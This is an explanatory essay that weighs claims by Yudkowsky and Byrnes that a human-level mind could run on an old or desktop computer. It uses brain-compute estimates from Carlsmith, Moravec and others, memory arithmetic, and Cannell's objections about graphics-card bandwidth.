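# Could a human-level mind run on a desktop computer? Algorithmic efficiency and the slowness of neurons

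## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long disagreed about how much hardware a machine would need to think as well as a person. One common method is to estimate how much computation the brain's nerve cells do each second and assume the machine must match it. Some researchers think this method greatly overestimates the hardware needed. They see the brain as a wasteful design that evolution built from slow parts, and they think a human-level mind could run on an ordinary desktop computer if anyone knew how to write the software.

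Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the most extreme version of the claim. He made it almost in passing, in a late 2021 chatroom debate with Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI governance. Bensinger edited and posted the logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing whether a few great powers could restrict access to AI as they had mostly done with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky objected that AI has a software component, which new ideas can make orders of magnitude more efficient on the same hardware. Ngo asked how much improvement people could get from existing machines.

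Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably get a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, to run a human-equivalent intelligence at human speed, perhaps with clumsier motor control. He also would not be surprised if the best humans could eventually do was run such a mind on a home computer from 1995, though getting fairly close to that might take a hundred or a thousand years. Ngo had in mind about a decade of work, so neither answer quite addressed his question.

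The remark about the 286 is about what is possible, since it assumes a programmer of unlimited skill. The remark about 1995 is about what people would eventually find, and its timescale doesn't support expecting a mind on a home computer soon. Yudkowsky didn't show how he arrived at either claim. Earlier in the same conversation, though, he explained why he distrusts the usual method of estimating from the brain. People and AI systems both consume energy, but in such different ways that you can't infer much about one's power use from the other's, and he expects the same to be true of computation.

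Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes both remarks and knew of no written justification for them. He has defended a much weaker claim at length. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 would be enough to run it at 20% of human speed or better. He still stood by both figures in June 2024.

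His bar for "human-level" is high. He means an AI that can do innovative science as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found both game theory and modern computing. His assumptions are generous in the other direction: he supposes that the world has known for three years how to build such an AI, and that programmers have spent those years making it cheaper to run. So the 75% is a conditional probability. It answers the question whether the PC would be enough if somebody had already solved the rest, and it carries no date. (For the date he has a separate and much vaguer guess, "probably 5–25 years" in *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025.)

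Many people disagreed with Byrnes. When he wrote, the median estimate among 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that running human-level AI, five years after its first demonstration, would take the equivalent of about 3,600 of his graphics cards. The AI they were asked about was also much less capable than von Neumann. Byrnes suspected that many of them were assuming no important new algorithms would appear between 2023 and human-level AI, an assumption he rejects.

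The idea is much older than either man. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the imitation game now known as the Turing test, Turing (1950) reported estimates of the brain's storage ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the lower estimates and thought that higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of that storage. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man", who has no store of visual impressions to match. He also thought that machines were already fast enough. The parts of a 1950 computer that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which he counted as a margin of safety. He saw programming as the remaining problem. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, he estimated that sixty people could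 write the program in fifty years, which comes to about 10⁹ digits. He then proposed a quicker way, which was to build a machine that learns like a child.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held much the same view half a century later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He held that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. But he also reported that most researchers thought human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would come.

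### Speed, memory and the cost of learning

These standards differ in difficulty. From here on, human-level capability means performance equal to a capable human's across intellectual work, including learning new tasks. Von Neumann's standard is well above that, and passing for a blind man in Turing's game may be below it. A desktop-scale machine is a computer that one person can buy and keep on a desk, such as a PC with one high-end graphics card.

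Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The RTX 4090, a graphics card, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ (83 trillion) FLOP/s because it has thousands of small processors working in parallel.

A program's speed also depends on how quickly the processor can read data from memory. Memory holds a machine's program and data, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from it. The RTX 4090's bandwidth is about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) per second. Dividing the card's speed by its bandwidth gives 83 operations per byte, so a program that does fewer operations with each byte it fetches will leave much of the card idle. Two programs with the same number of operations can therefore run at very different speeds on the same card.

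Running compute is the computation needed to operate a mind or model, and training compute is the computation needed to produce it. The ratio between the two varies enormously. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. He also cites an estimate for AI systems, which he takes to be an extrapolation from language models, that puts the same ratio at several hundred million. A mind that fits on a desktop might therefore still have needed a warehouse of computers to train. Byrnes's two probabilities and Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 are about running compute only.

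### The 286 put to the arithmetic

The original 286 ran at up to 12.5 million clock ticks per second (12.5 MHz). The datasheet for a later version, Renesas' *80C286 High Performance Microprocessor with Memory Management and Protection* (2008), lists speeds up to 25 MHz. To be fair to the claim, this report uses the faster chip.

| Machine | Peak speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 286, fastest version (25 MHz) | about 3.6 million whole-number additions per second | 16 megabytes (MB) at most |
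| Pentium PC of mid-1995 (133 MHz) | about 219 million instructions per second | 4 GB at most; home machines had a small fraction of this |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | about 83 trillion FLOP/s | 24 GB |

The rows count somewhat different operations, so only the large ratios are meaningful. From the 286 to the RTX 4090, speed grew by a factor of about 23 million, but memory grew by a factor of only 1,500. Bandwidth grew by a factor of about 40,000, from the 25 MB per second that Intersil, another maker of the 286, gives for the chip.

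Byrnes relays one objection to the 286 version and finds it plausible. It is that real-time vision takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every video frame, which is already more than the chip can do. The arithmetic supports this for the most straightforward way of seeing. A small grey image of 320 by 240 pixels has 76,800 pixels. At 25 frames a second, that is 1.92 million pixels a second, which leaves the fastest 286 thirteen clock ticks for each. One addition takes about seven ticks and one multiplication about thirteen. A basic edge-detecting filter multiplies and adds nine times per pixel, which takes about 180 ticks, so a single frame would take over half a second.

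But a program need not look at every pixel. If it samples one in sixteen, it has about 200 ticks for each, and once it has found its target, it can process only a small window around that spot in later frames. Human eyes are also selective, seeing sharply only within a patch about one degree wide and rather badly elsewhere. The pixel count therefore rules out processing every pixel of every frame, but not more selective designs. And a mind that only reads and types, like the player in Turing's game, has no video to process.

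Such a mind still has to know things, and this is a harder problem for the 286, which can address only 16 MB of memory. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to do what humans do with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to compensate by working things out afresh each time. Sixteen megabytes is about 134 million bits, or some 2.8 million words of plain English text, perhaps thirty books, and the program has to fit in the same space. Spread over the first 25 years of a life, it would allow one new bit every six seconds. Compression would let the memory hold several times as much, but it would add work for a processor that has no spare capacity. Turing guessed low and did not require his machine to see, but he still allowed it seven times as much memory.

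A program can get round this by using a disk as an extension of its memory. Renesas lists a gigabyte of this virtual memory for each task, more than eight times Turing's allowance. Byrnes himself argues that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint to recall an old memory. So a mind that kept most of its knowledge on a disk is not absurd. It would be slow, though, because it would have to wait for the disk whenever it needed to recall something it rarely used, and Yudkowsky's claim included human speed.

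The 286 version of the claim is probably false as Yudkowsky stated it, more because of memory than speed. This isn't proven, because nobody knows how little stored knowledge a human-level mind could work with. Yudkowsky also hedged the remark. The 1995 home computer version is harder to dismiss, because that machine's processor is about sixty times faster than the fastest 286 and can address 256 times as much memory, although hardly any household had bought that much. Byrnes declines to argue about either machine. He points out that if an RTX 4090 is enough, a human-level mind can already run on hardware in private homes (he cites sales of about 130,000 cards), and whether it could also run on something weaker makes no difference to what governments can control.

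### The argument in order

Arithmetic this simple cannot settle the case of the gaming PC. That depends on the argument behind it, which has three premises:

1. Evolution did not optimise the brain's design for intellectual work. It improves things by small steps, each of which has to pay off at once, and it had barely begun to select for skills such as writing software or inventing technology.
2. Neurons are slow, and their slowness forces the brain into wasteful methods that a faster machine would not need.
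3. A better designer, with faster parts and a view of the whole, could remove the waste.

Someone can accept any one of these premises and reject the others. Byrnes puts little weight on the premise about evolution. When people suggest a better architecture for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already uses it or something better, and he guesses that dropping irrelevant functions such as the sense of smell would save perhaps a factor of two. He puts more weight on the slowness of neurons. He thinks the whole cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a massive workaround for how slowly neurons pass signals.

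Byrnes illustrates the removal of waste with an analogy to video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its circuits exactly struggled to do so in real time on a 3,000 MHz PC, while rougher imitations had played the same games on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s. Copying the hardware exactly took over a hundred times more computing power than doing the same job in whatever way suited the new machine. Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons likewise takes about 100 times more computation than a sensible program for whatever the neurons compute, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number. One weakness of the analogy is that the people who wrote the rough imitations knew what a Super Nintendo game was supposed to do, and nobody yet has comparable knowledge of the brain.

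The premises also leave out how much waste there has to be. Byrnes takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative ceiling for what the brain's work requires. If he is right, one RTX 4090 nearly matches the brain before any waste is removed, and his version of the claim depends very little on the argument about evolution and slow neurons. The version for a 1995 home computer depends on it heavily, because a better design would have to do the brain's job with about one operation for every 460,000 allowed by the same ceiling. On a 286, it would have to use one for every 28 million.

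## How much computing and storage the brain uses

The human brain has human-level capability by definition, so the computation it performs is enough to run a human-level mind. A better design might need less, so the brain's computation is an upper bound on the minimum required.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to work out where that bound lies. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts, mostly neuroscientists, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compares the exercise to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. If you can work out how many bricks would replace that much steel, you'll know a number that is enough. You won't know the smallest number that would do, because you have studied only one bridge, not the limits of bridge-building.

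The bound applies only to a designer who knows what the brain does and can write it down as a program. Someone without that knowledge might still build a human-level mind in a cruder way, and nothing about the brain limits how much computation that would take. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The first is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of work, and make up for it with brute force.

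Researchers are a long way from knowing the brain's methods. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in the chip, they found structure in the data but no useful explanation of how the chip processes information. The figures below are therefore estimates of how much computation would be enough in principle, and they don't show that anyone is close to using it well.

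### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which means working out what brain cells do to one another and counting the arithmetic it would take to reproduce that. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre to its junctions with other neurons. These junctions are called synapses. When the spike arrives, the synapse releases chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down, by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. If the pushes add up to enough, the next neuron fires too. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and the core of the method is a single multiplication:

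computation per second = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per synaptic event

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. Most estimates put the average number of synapses per neuron between 1,000 and 10,000, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second, mainly because spikes use energy. Many older estimates of the brain's computation assumed an average of about 100, a rate that some neurons can exceed. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, which found that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron, or one every six seconds. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Direct recordings with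 electrodes tend to show higher rates, but they probably overrepresent the busiest cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

The last input is the number of FLOP each event takes. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so on the simplest view the receiving neuron only has to add the strength of the synapse to a running total, which is one FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. His high estimate is 100 FLOP per event. That covers the 40 FLOP that Rahul Sarpeshkar proposes to account for how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for things nobody has thought of.

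Byrnes starts from the same formula but uses lower estimates. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵. As far as he can tell, the higher number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and from a calculation that rounded several numbers up and assumed every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also accepts one FLOP per event. He cites a model in which the synapses on a pyramidal cell do little more than logical ANDs and ORs, which would take far less than one FLOP each, though he strongly suspects that real synapses do other things too.

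| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per event | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

The top of his range is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but he thinks 0.1 spikes per second is the better guess, which would give 10¹³ FLOP/s.

In this table, the number of synapses and the firing rate can each change the estimate by a factor of ten, and the computation needed per synaptic event can change it by a factor of a hundred. The choice of what to count can matter more than any of these. Many brain simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 10¹⁷ updates per second, at least a thousand times the number of synaptic events. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates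 as an engineering problem and leaves them out of his estimate.

Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed to determine whether each simulated neuron fires. This may be significant even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. A synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once in several seconds, while a neuron's voltage may need to be recalculated every millisecond. The total depends on how detailed the model of each neuron is.

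| How the neuron is modelled | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | RTX 4090 cards at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ | about 0.1 |
| A compact spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | about 16 |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 1,400 |
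| A seven-layer neural network trained to imitate one cortical cell | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | about 24 million |

The estimate grows by a factor of 200 million from the first row to the last. No other input varies nearly as much. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, so he uses the first three rows as his range for firing decisions, which happens to match his range for synapses. He expects learning to take about as much computation as the synaptic events themselves, partly because the usual way of training an artificial network only about doubles the computation needed to run it. He thinks chemical signals that spread more widely through the brain add little, because most are slower and less precisely targeted.

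His best guess for the whole brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He thinks this would more likely than not be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take twelve RTX 4090s at their ordinary speed. At the low precision he thinks is adequate, a single card can come close to it on the arithmetic it handles best, so the difference between his best guess and Byrnes's ceiling matters less than it seems. A bigger difference is that Byrnes's ceiling has no separate entry for firing decisions. This hardly matters if a neuron is as simple as the first row of the table, since firing decisions then add only 10¹³ FLOP/s. But if capturing what a neuron does takes Izhikevich's model, firing decisions alone come to thirteen times Byrnes's ceiling.

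### What it costs to imitate a neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London described the seven-layer network in 2020. They started with a very detailed simulation of one large cell from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its behavior, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals arriving at its synapses. Simpler networks did badly, but one with seven layers and 128 channels in each layer accounted for about 95% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

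An RTX 4090 running at peak speed could imitate about 4,000 such cells in real time. If a human-level mind requires that much computation for each of the brain's neurons, a desktop computer cannot come close to running one.

Carlsmith takes the result seriously as a sign of hidden complexity but gives several reasons to doubt that reading. Beniaguev and his colleagues thought that a smaller network could probably do the same, and they published their data so that others could look for one. They also required very precise predictions of both the voltage and the individual spikes, and the brain may not depend on that much precision. And a system that takes a supercomputer to predict, as a hurricane may, can't necessarily do a supercomputer's work. The three researchers proposed a good test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising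 handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very skeptical that this would work, but success would make the high estimates much harder to dismiss.

Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, offered an argument for low estimates. A neuron receives most of its input through branching fibres called dendrites. Each branch can do some processing of its own, but there can't be more branches than inputs, so the extra work is limited. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and a threshold operation takes ten FLOP, adding up the inputs and applying one threshold operation takes about 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold operation, raises the total only to 1,120 FLOP.

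This works if the simulation already processes every input at every time step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, as in the low estimates, updating a few hundred dendritic branches every millisecond could easily account for most of the computation. Carlsmith points this out, and he considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

Byrnes thinks that estimates of this kind answer a different question from the one that matters. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, while the simulated calculator multiplies them. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude longer, because the laptop has to track how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another from moment to moment. The exact copy of the Super Nintendo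 was slow for the same reason.

A simulation has to compute the physical behavior of every part, including behavior that makes no difference to the result. For example, in an early version of their work, Beniaguev and his colleagues reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it had learned to imitate. The network still imitates the cell's behavior, so a program written by someone who knew the cell's function might need even less computation.

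Biologists know what a few neurons are for. One neuron in the locust helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the electrical behavior of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking a logarithm, multiplying and adding. A computer can do that arithmetic directly in a few operations, while simulating one second of a single neuron's activity with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes about 1.2 million.

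But a simple model that reproduces a circuit's output may still leave out details that matter. In another well-studied circuit, about thirty neurons produce the rhythms that move a crab's stomach. Simple models reproduce these rhythms well, and very different settings of the neurons' properties give almost the same rhythm. Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit for many years, told Carlsmith that the details of these properties also help the circuit change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most models can't do. Circuits like these are also the ones that scientists found easiest to understand, so they may be simpler than the rest of the brain.

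The calculator example is convincing evidence that faithfully simulating a brain takes more computation than a mind needs. How much more depends on what neurons turn out to be doing. Byrnes guesses, without support, that the factor is 100, which would lower his ceiling from 10¹⁴ to 10¹² FLOP/s. He keeps the higher figure and treats the difference as a margin of safety.

### Estimates that begin somewhere else

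In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation it would take to do the brain's work, starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He could describe the retina's job, so he used it to try to avoid the question of what a neuron does. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed into the retina, and about a million fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. He estimated that its work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, and multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

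That almost exactly matches Byrnes's figure, but it doesn't strongly support it. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the count of synaptic events, because nobody is sure what it takes to reproduce everything a retina does, and because the retina may not be representative of the brain. Signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction, for example, and it lacks some important kinds of dendritic processing. Recent attempts to predict the output of retinal cells with deep neural networks also suggest much higher figures. The most computationally demanding cell models Carlsmith examined, including some of retinal cells, take between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. Even at the bottom of that range, a separate network for each of the retina's million output cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence too, because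 they may be as wasteful as the simulated calculator.

Other researchers have scaled up from different tasks. Eric Drexler, for instance, compared AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would match the whole brain.

*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a huge random network. The group chose it because large computers often do more work moving data than calculating with it, and the group suspects the same is true of the brain. It estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to carry signals from place to place.

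AI Impacts estimates the brain's score at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The best computer on this test in November 2014 was Sequoia, a supercomputer that cost about $250 million. It scored 23 trillion, near the bottom of the brain's range.

This is the same count of synaptic events under a different name, so it can't confirm the count, but it avoids having to estimate how many FLOP each event takes. Carlsmith reports that AI Impacts also converted the result into FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two measures in existing supercomputers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. That is far above Byrnes's ceiling, but engineers built those supercomputers to do a great deal of arithmetic for each unit of communication, and a brain need not have the same balance.

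The TEPS figure is more worrying for a desktop machine if we don't convert it. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes per second from memory. If following one connection means fetching one byte, the card would fall short of the brain by a factor of 18 to 640. It can do almost enough arithmetic to reach Byrnes's ceiling, so any bottleneck is probably memory bandwidth.

Physics also sets an upper limit. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. With the brain's 20 watts, at most about 2 × 10²² such irreversible operations are possible per second. Every estimate in this section falls below this limit, including the one that models each neuron as a seven-layer network.

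### How much a person remembers

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) estimated in 1986 how much information an adult has in long-term memory. He based his estimates on how fast people learn and forget new material, and on how much information various everyday abilities seem to require. The results were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB, close to the storage Turing had allowed his machine for the imitation game.

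Byrnes's first estimate was a hundred times higher, about 10 GB. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information a language model stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. From a rough comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, he guessed that the amount one person stores would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, which makes 10¹¹ bits for the whole cortex. As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seemed to him rather too much, if anything.

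Counting synapses gives a much larger answer. Studies that Carlsmith cites estimate that one synapse stores between a quarter of a bit and about five bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is between 3 and 60 terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 GB). Byrnes's 10 GB is about one bit for every thousand synapses.

Byrnes has two explanations for why a brain would use so many synapses to store so little. One is that synapses calculate as well as store, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The other is that the brain stores duplicates. The visual cortex consists of many small patches, each of which handles its own part of the visual field and has to learn for itself how to detect an edge. An ordinary program would store one edge detector and use it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no comparably neat explanation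 for most of the rest.

In June 2024, Byrnes withdrew the 10 GB figure after a commenter reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At one megabyte each, those books come to 9 GB. Byrnes thought that clever compression might shrink that much ordinary English prose to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised telephone books, which are much harder to compress. This doesn't prove that 10 GB is too low, but it leaves little room for everything else Peek knew. Byrnes is now comfortable only with a limit of about 100 GB.

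The new limit is probably too high. Reaching it in 25 years would require storing about 1,000 bits every second, and he already considered 100 a lot. The limit still raises doubts about the gaming PC claim, because it exceeds the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory.

| Size of the store | RTX 4090 cards needed to hold it | Times per second that one card's bandwidth could read it all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 1 | 100 |
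| 100 GB | 5 | 10 |
| 12.5 terabytes (one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses) | 521 | 0.08, or once every 12.5 seconds |

Byrnes guesses that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If everything the mind knows took up 10 GB, the card could read all of it thirty times in that time. If it took up 100 GB, the same bandwidth would allow three passes, but the data wouldn't fit on one card. Five cards could hold it and together read it fifteen times per thought. A PC with one card would have to keep most of it in slower main memory or on a disk, and fetch what it needed.

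In his footnote on the correction, Byrnes writes that the change from 10 GB to 100 GB has no strong consequences for his view, because he had already allowed a wide margin. This is reasonable for bandwidth, since three passes per thought is far more than a mind should need if, as he argues, most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment. It is less convincing for capacity. He originally argued that the store would fit on the card with space to spare, which is true near 10 GB but not at 100 GB. He could still make the weaker claim that the card only has to hold the active part of the mind's knowledge, with the rest stored elsewhere in the PC, but that assumes the program can predict which part it will need.

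### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who has published his own brain-based forecasts of AI, thinks Byrnes is measuring the wrong thing. He criticised a draft of the post, and the two continued the argument in the comments on the published version. Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second as the better estimate, but he denies that a graphics card with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can handle them.

Cannell's first point is that graphics cards are inefficient at simulating sparse connections. A card reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a grid representing the brain's wiring is mostly zeros, and most of the card's multiplications are by zero. Cannell estimates that 10¹⁴ synapses would take up a grid of at least 10¹⁵ entries. Updating that grid 100 times per second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,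 or about 1,200 cards. He expects the problem to be worse for the cerebellum, whose connections are even sparser.

Memory bandwidth is a second problem. A single mind has only one stream of thought, so the card would use each connection strength only once each time it fetched it from memory. Cannell estimates that this takes about one byte of memory traffic per operation, so 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The RTX 4090 can supply a hundredth of that, and he concludes that running the model would take a hundred cards. That number covers only the traffic. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take more than 4,000 cards.

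Byrnes could reply that the brain holds far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of knowledge, so a program doesn't need to hold that much either. Cannell agrees that the true information content is probably much smaller, but he argues that a compressed memory takes more work to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but to find out what is at a single point, the computer has to run through all of the network's numbers. A lookup table for the same scene takes up far more space, but the computer can go almost straight to the entry it wants. Cannell thinks the brain's storage is large and fast like the table, and that squeezing it into 10 GB would save memory but increase the computation.

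Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, which on Cannell's account is the compact and laborious version. If Cannell is right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. Byrnes estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. He compares this with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work, running for 0.3 seconds, the length of a thought. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that is 3 × 10¹² FLOP. On these figures GPT-3 needs a tenth as many operations as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument predicts.

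Cannell recounted and found instead that the two are roughly equal, at about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the two passes through GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain's share. He also gave another reason for the brain's size. Its language areas learn from perhaps a hundred times less text than GPT-3 did, and a larger network can learn more from each example, so the extra synapses would mainly reduce how much experience the brain needs. The comparison is rough in any case, since it treats a pass through GPT-3 as the equivalent of a human thought.

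Cannell's hardware arithmetic is sound for a program that copies the brain's wiring. Byrnes mostly doesn't dispute it, but he argues that nobody would write such a program. An engineer who designs AI chips made an objection similar to Cannell's in the same comments, and calculated that the brain's connections would fill 68 terabytes. Byrnes replied that a program doesn't have to represent things the way the brain does. Where the brain represents an idea by activating a scattered set of neurons, a program could give the idea a serial number. He pointed out that existing AI systems handle language, images, speech and movement control with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. This is good evidence that each ability by itself can be compact, but weaker evidence about a mind that has all of them and keeps learning, which human-level capability requires.

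In the June 2024 corrections, Byrnes made a partial concession about learning. He wrote that he had been careless about the difference between a memory's capacity and the useful information in it, and that he now understood why a learner needs much more capacity than it fills. He suggests that the brain may hold a vast number of small, mostly false hypotheses about the world, each given very little credence, in case evidence gradually builds up for one of them. Only a mind that had finished learning could discard all of these and keep just a compact model of what it believes.

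Byrnes expects human-level AI to learn continuously, so he can't dismiss this as only a training issue. He kept his conclusion anyway because he guesses that updating the minor hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of synaptic events, since the cortex changes only in response to something surprising or confusing (footnote 17). For the rest, the mind could use a much smaller store containing only its main beliefs. He had lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's comments on the draft, when he suspected he was missing something. Once he understood what it was, he felt he had already allowed for it.

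The 1% is a guess, and the case for a single card depends heavily on it. If it is about right, a PC could keep the compact store on or near the card and the large one on disk, where 12.5 terabytes is a reasonable amount. If ordinary thinking requires consulting the large store, one card would need 12.5 seconds to read it through once, even if each synapse took only one bit and the whole store could fit in the card's own memory.

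## How well evolution optimised the brain

How much a better design could improve on the brain depends on how well evolution optimised it. People who argue about this often fail to distinguish three things that evolution might have optimised: the energy the brain spends on each operation, its wiring and layout (where its parts sit and how much fibre it takes to connect them), and its algorithm, the method by which those operations produce thinking.

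A mind can run on a desktop computer only if it needs few enough operations and little enough memory, and both depend on the algorithm. A pocket calculator could use almost no energy per step and have perfectly packed circuits, and still multiply 500 by 700 by adding up seven hundred 500s, so proving that its chip was nearly perfect wouldn't show whether it had a good way to multiply.

### Signs of a poor algorithm

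Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the main reasons to think the brain's algorithm is far from optimal. Evolution improved our ancestors' brains through random mutations, the shuffling of genes and selection, with no foresight. An animal with a half-rebuilt brain dies, so a lineage can only reach a new design through a series of working animals, whereas a programmer can leave a program broken for a month while rebuilding it. If no such series leads to a better design, selection won't produce it, however long it runs.

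Evolution also had little time. Yudkowsky estimates that about five million years separate *Australopithecus*, an apelike ancestor, from modern humans. That is about 200,000 generations, and about 1% of the half billion years that animals have had nervous systems. Science and programming are far more recent, so selection has hardly begun to act on people's ability to do them. Yudkowsky is amazed that people can program computers at all with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows.

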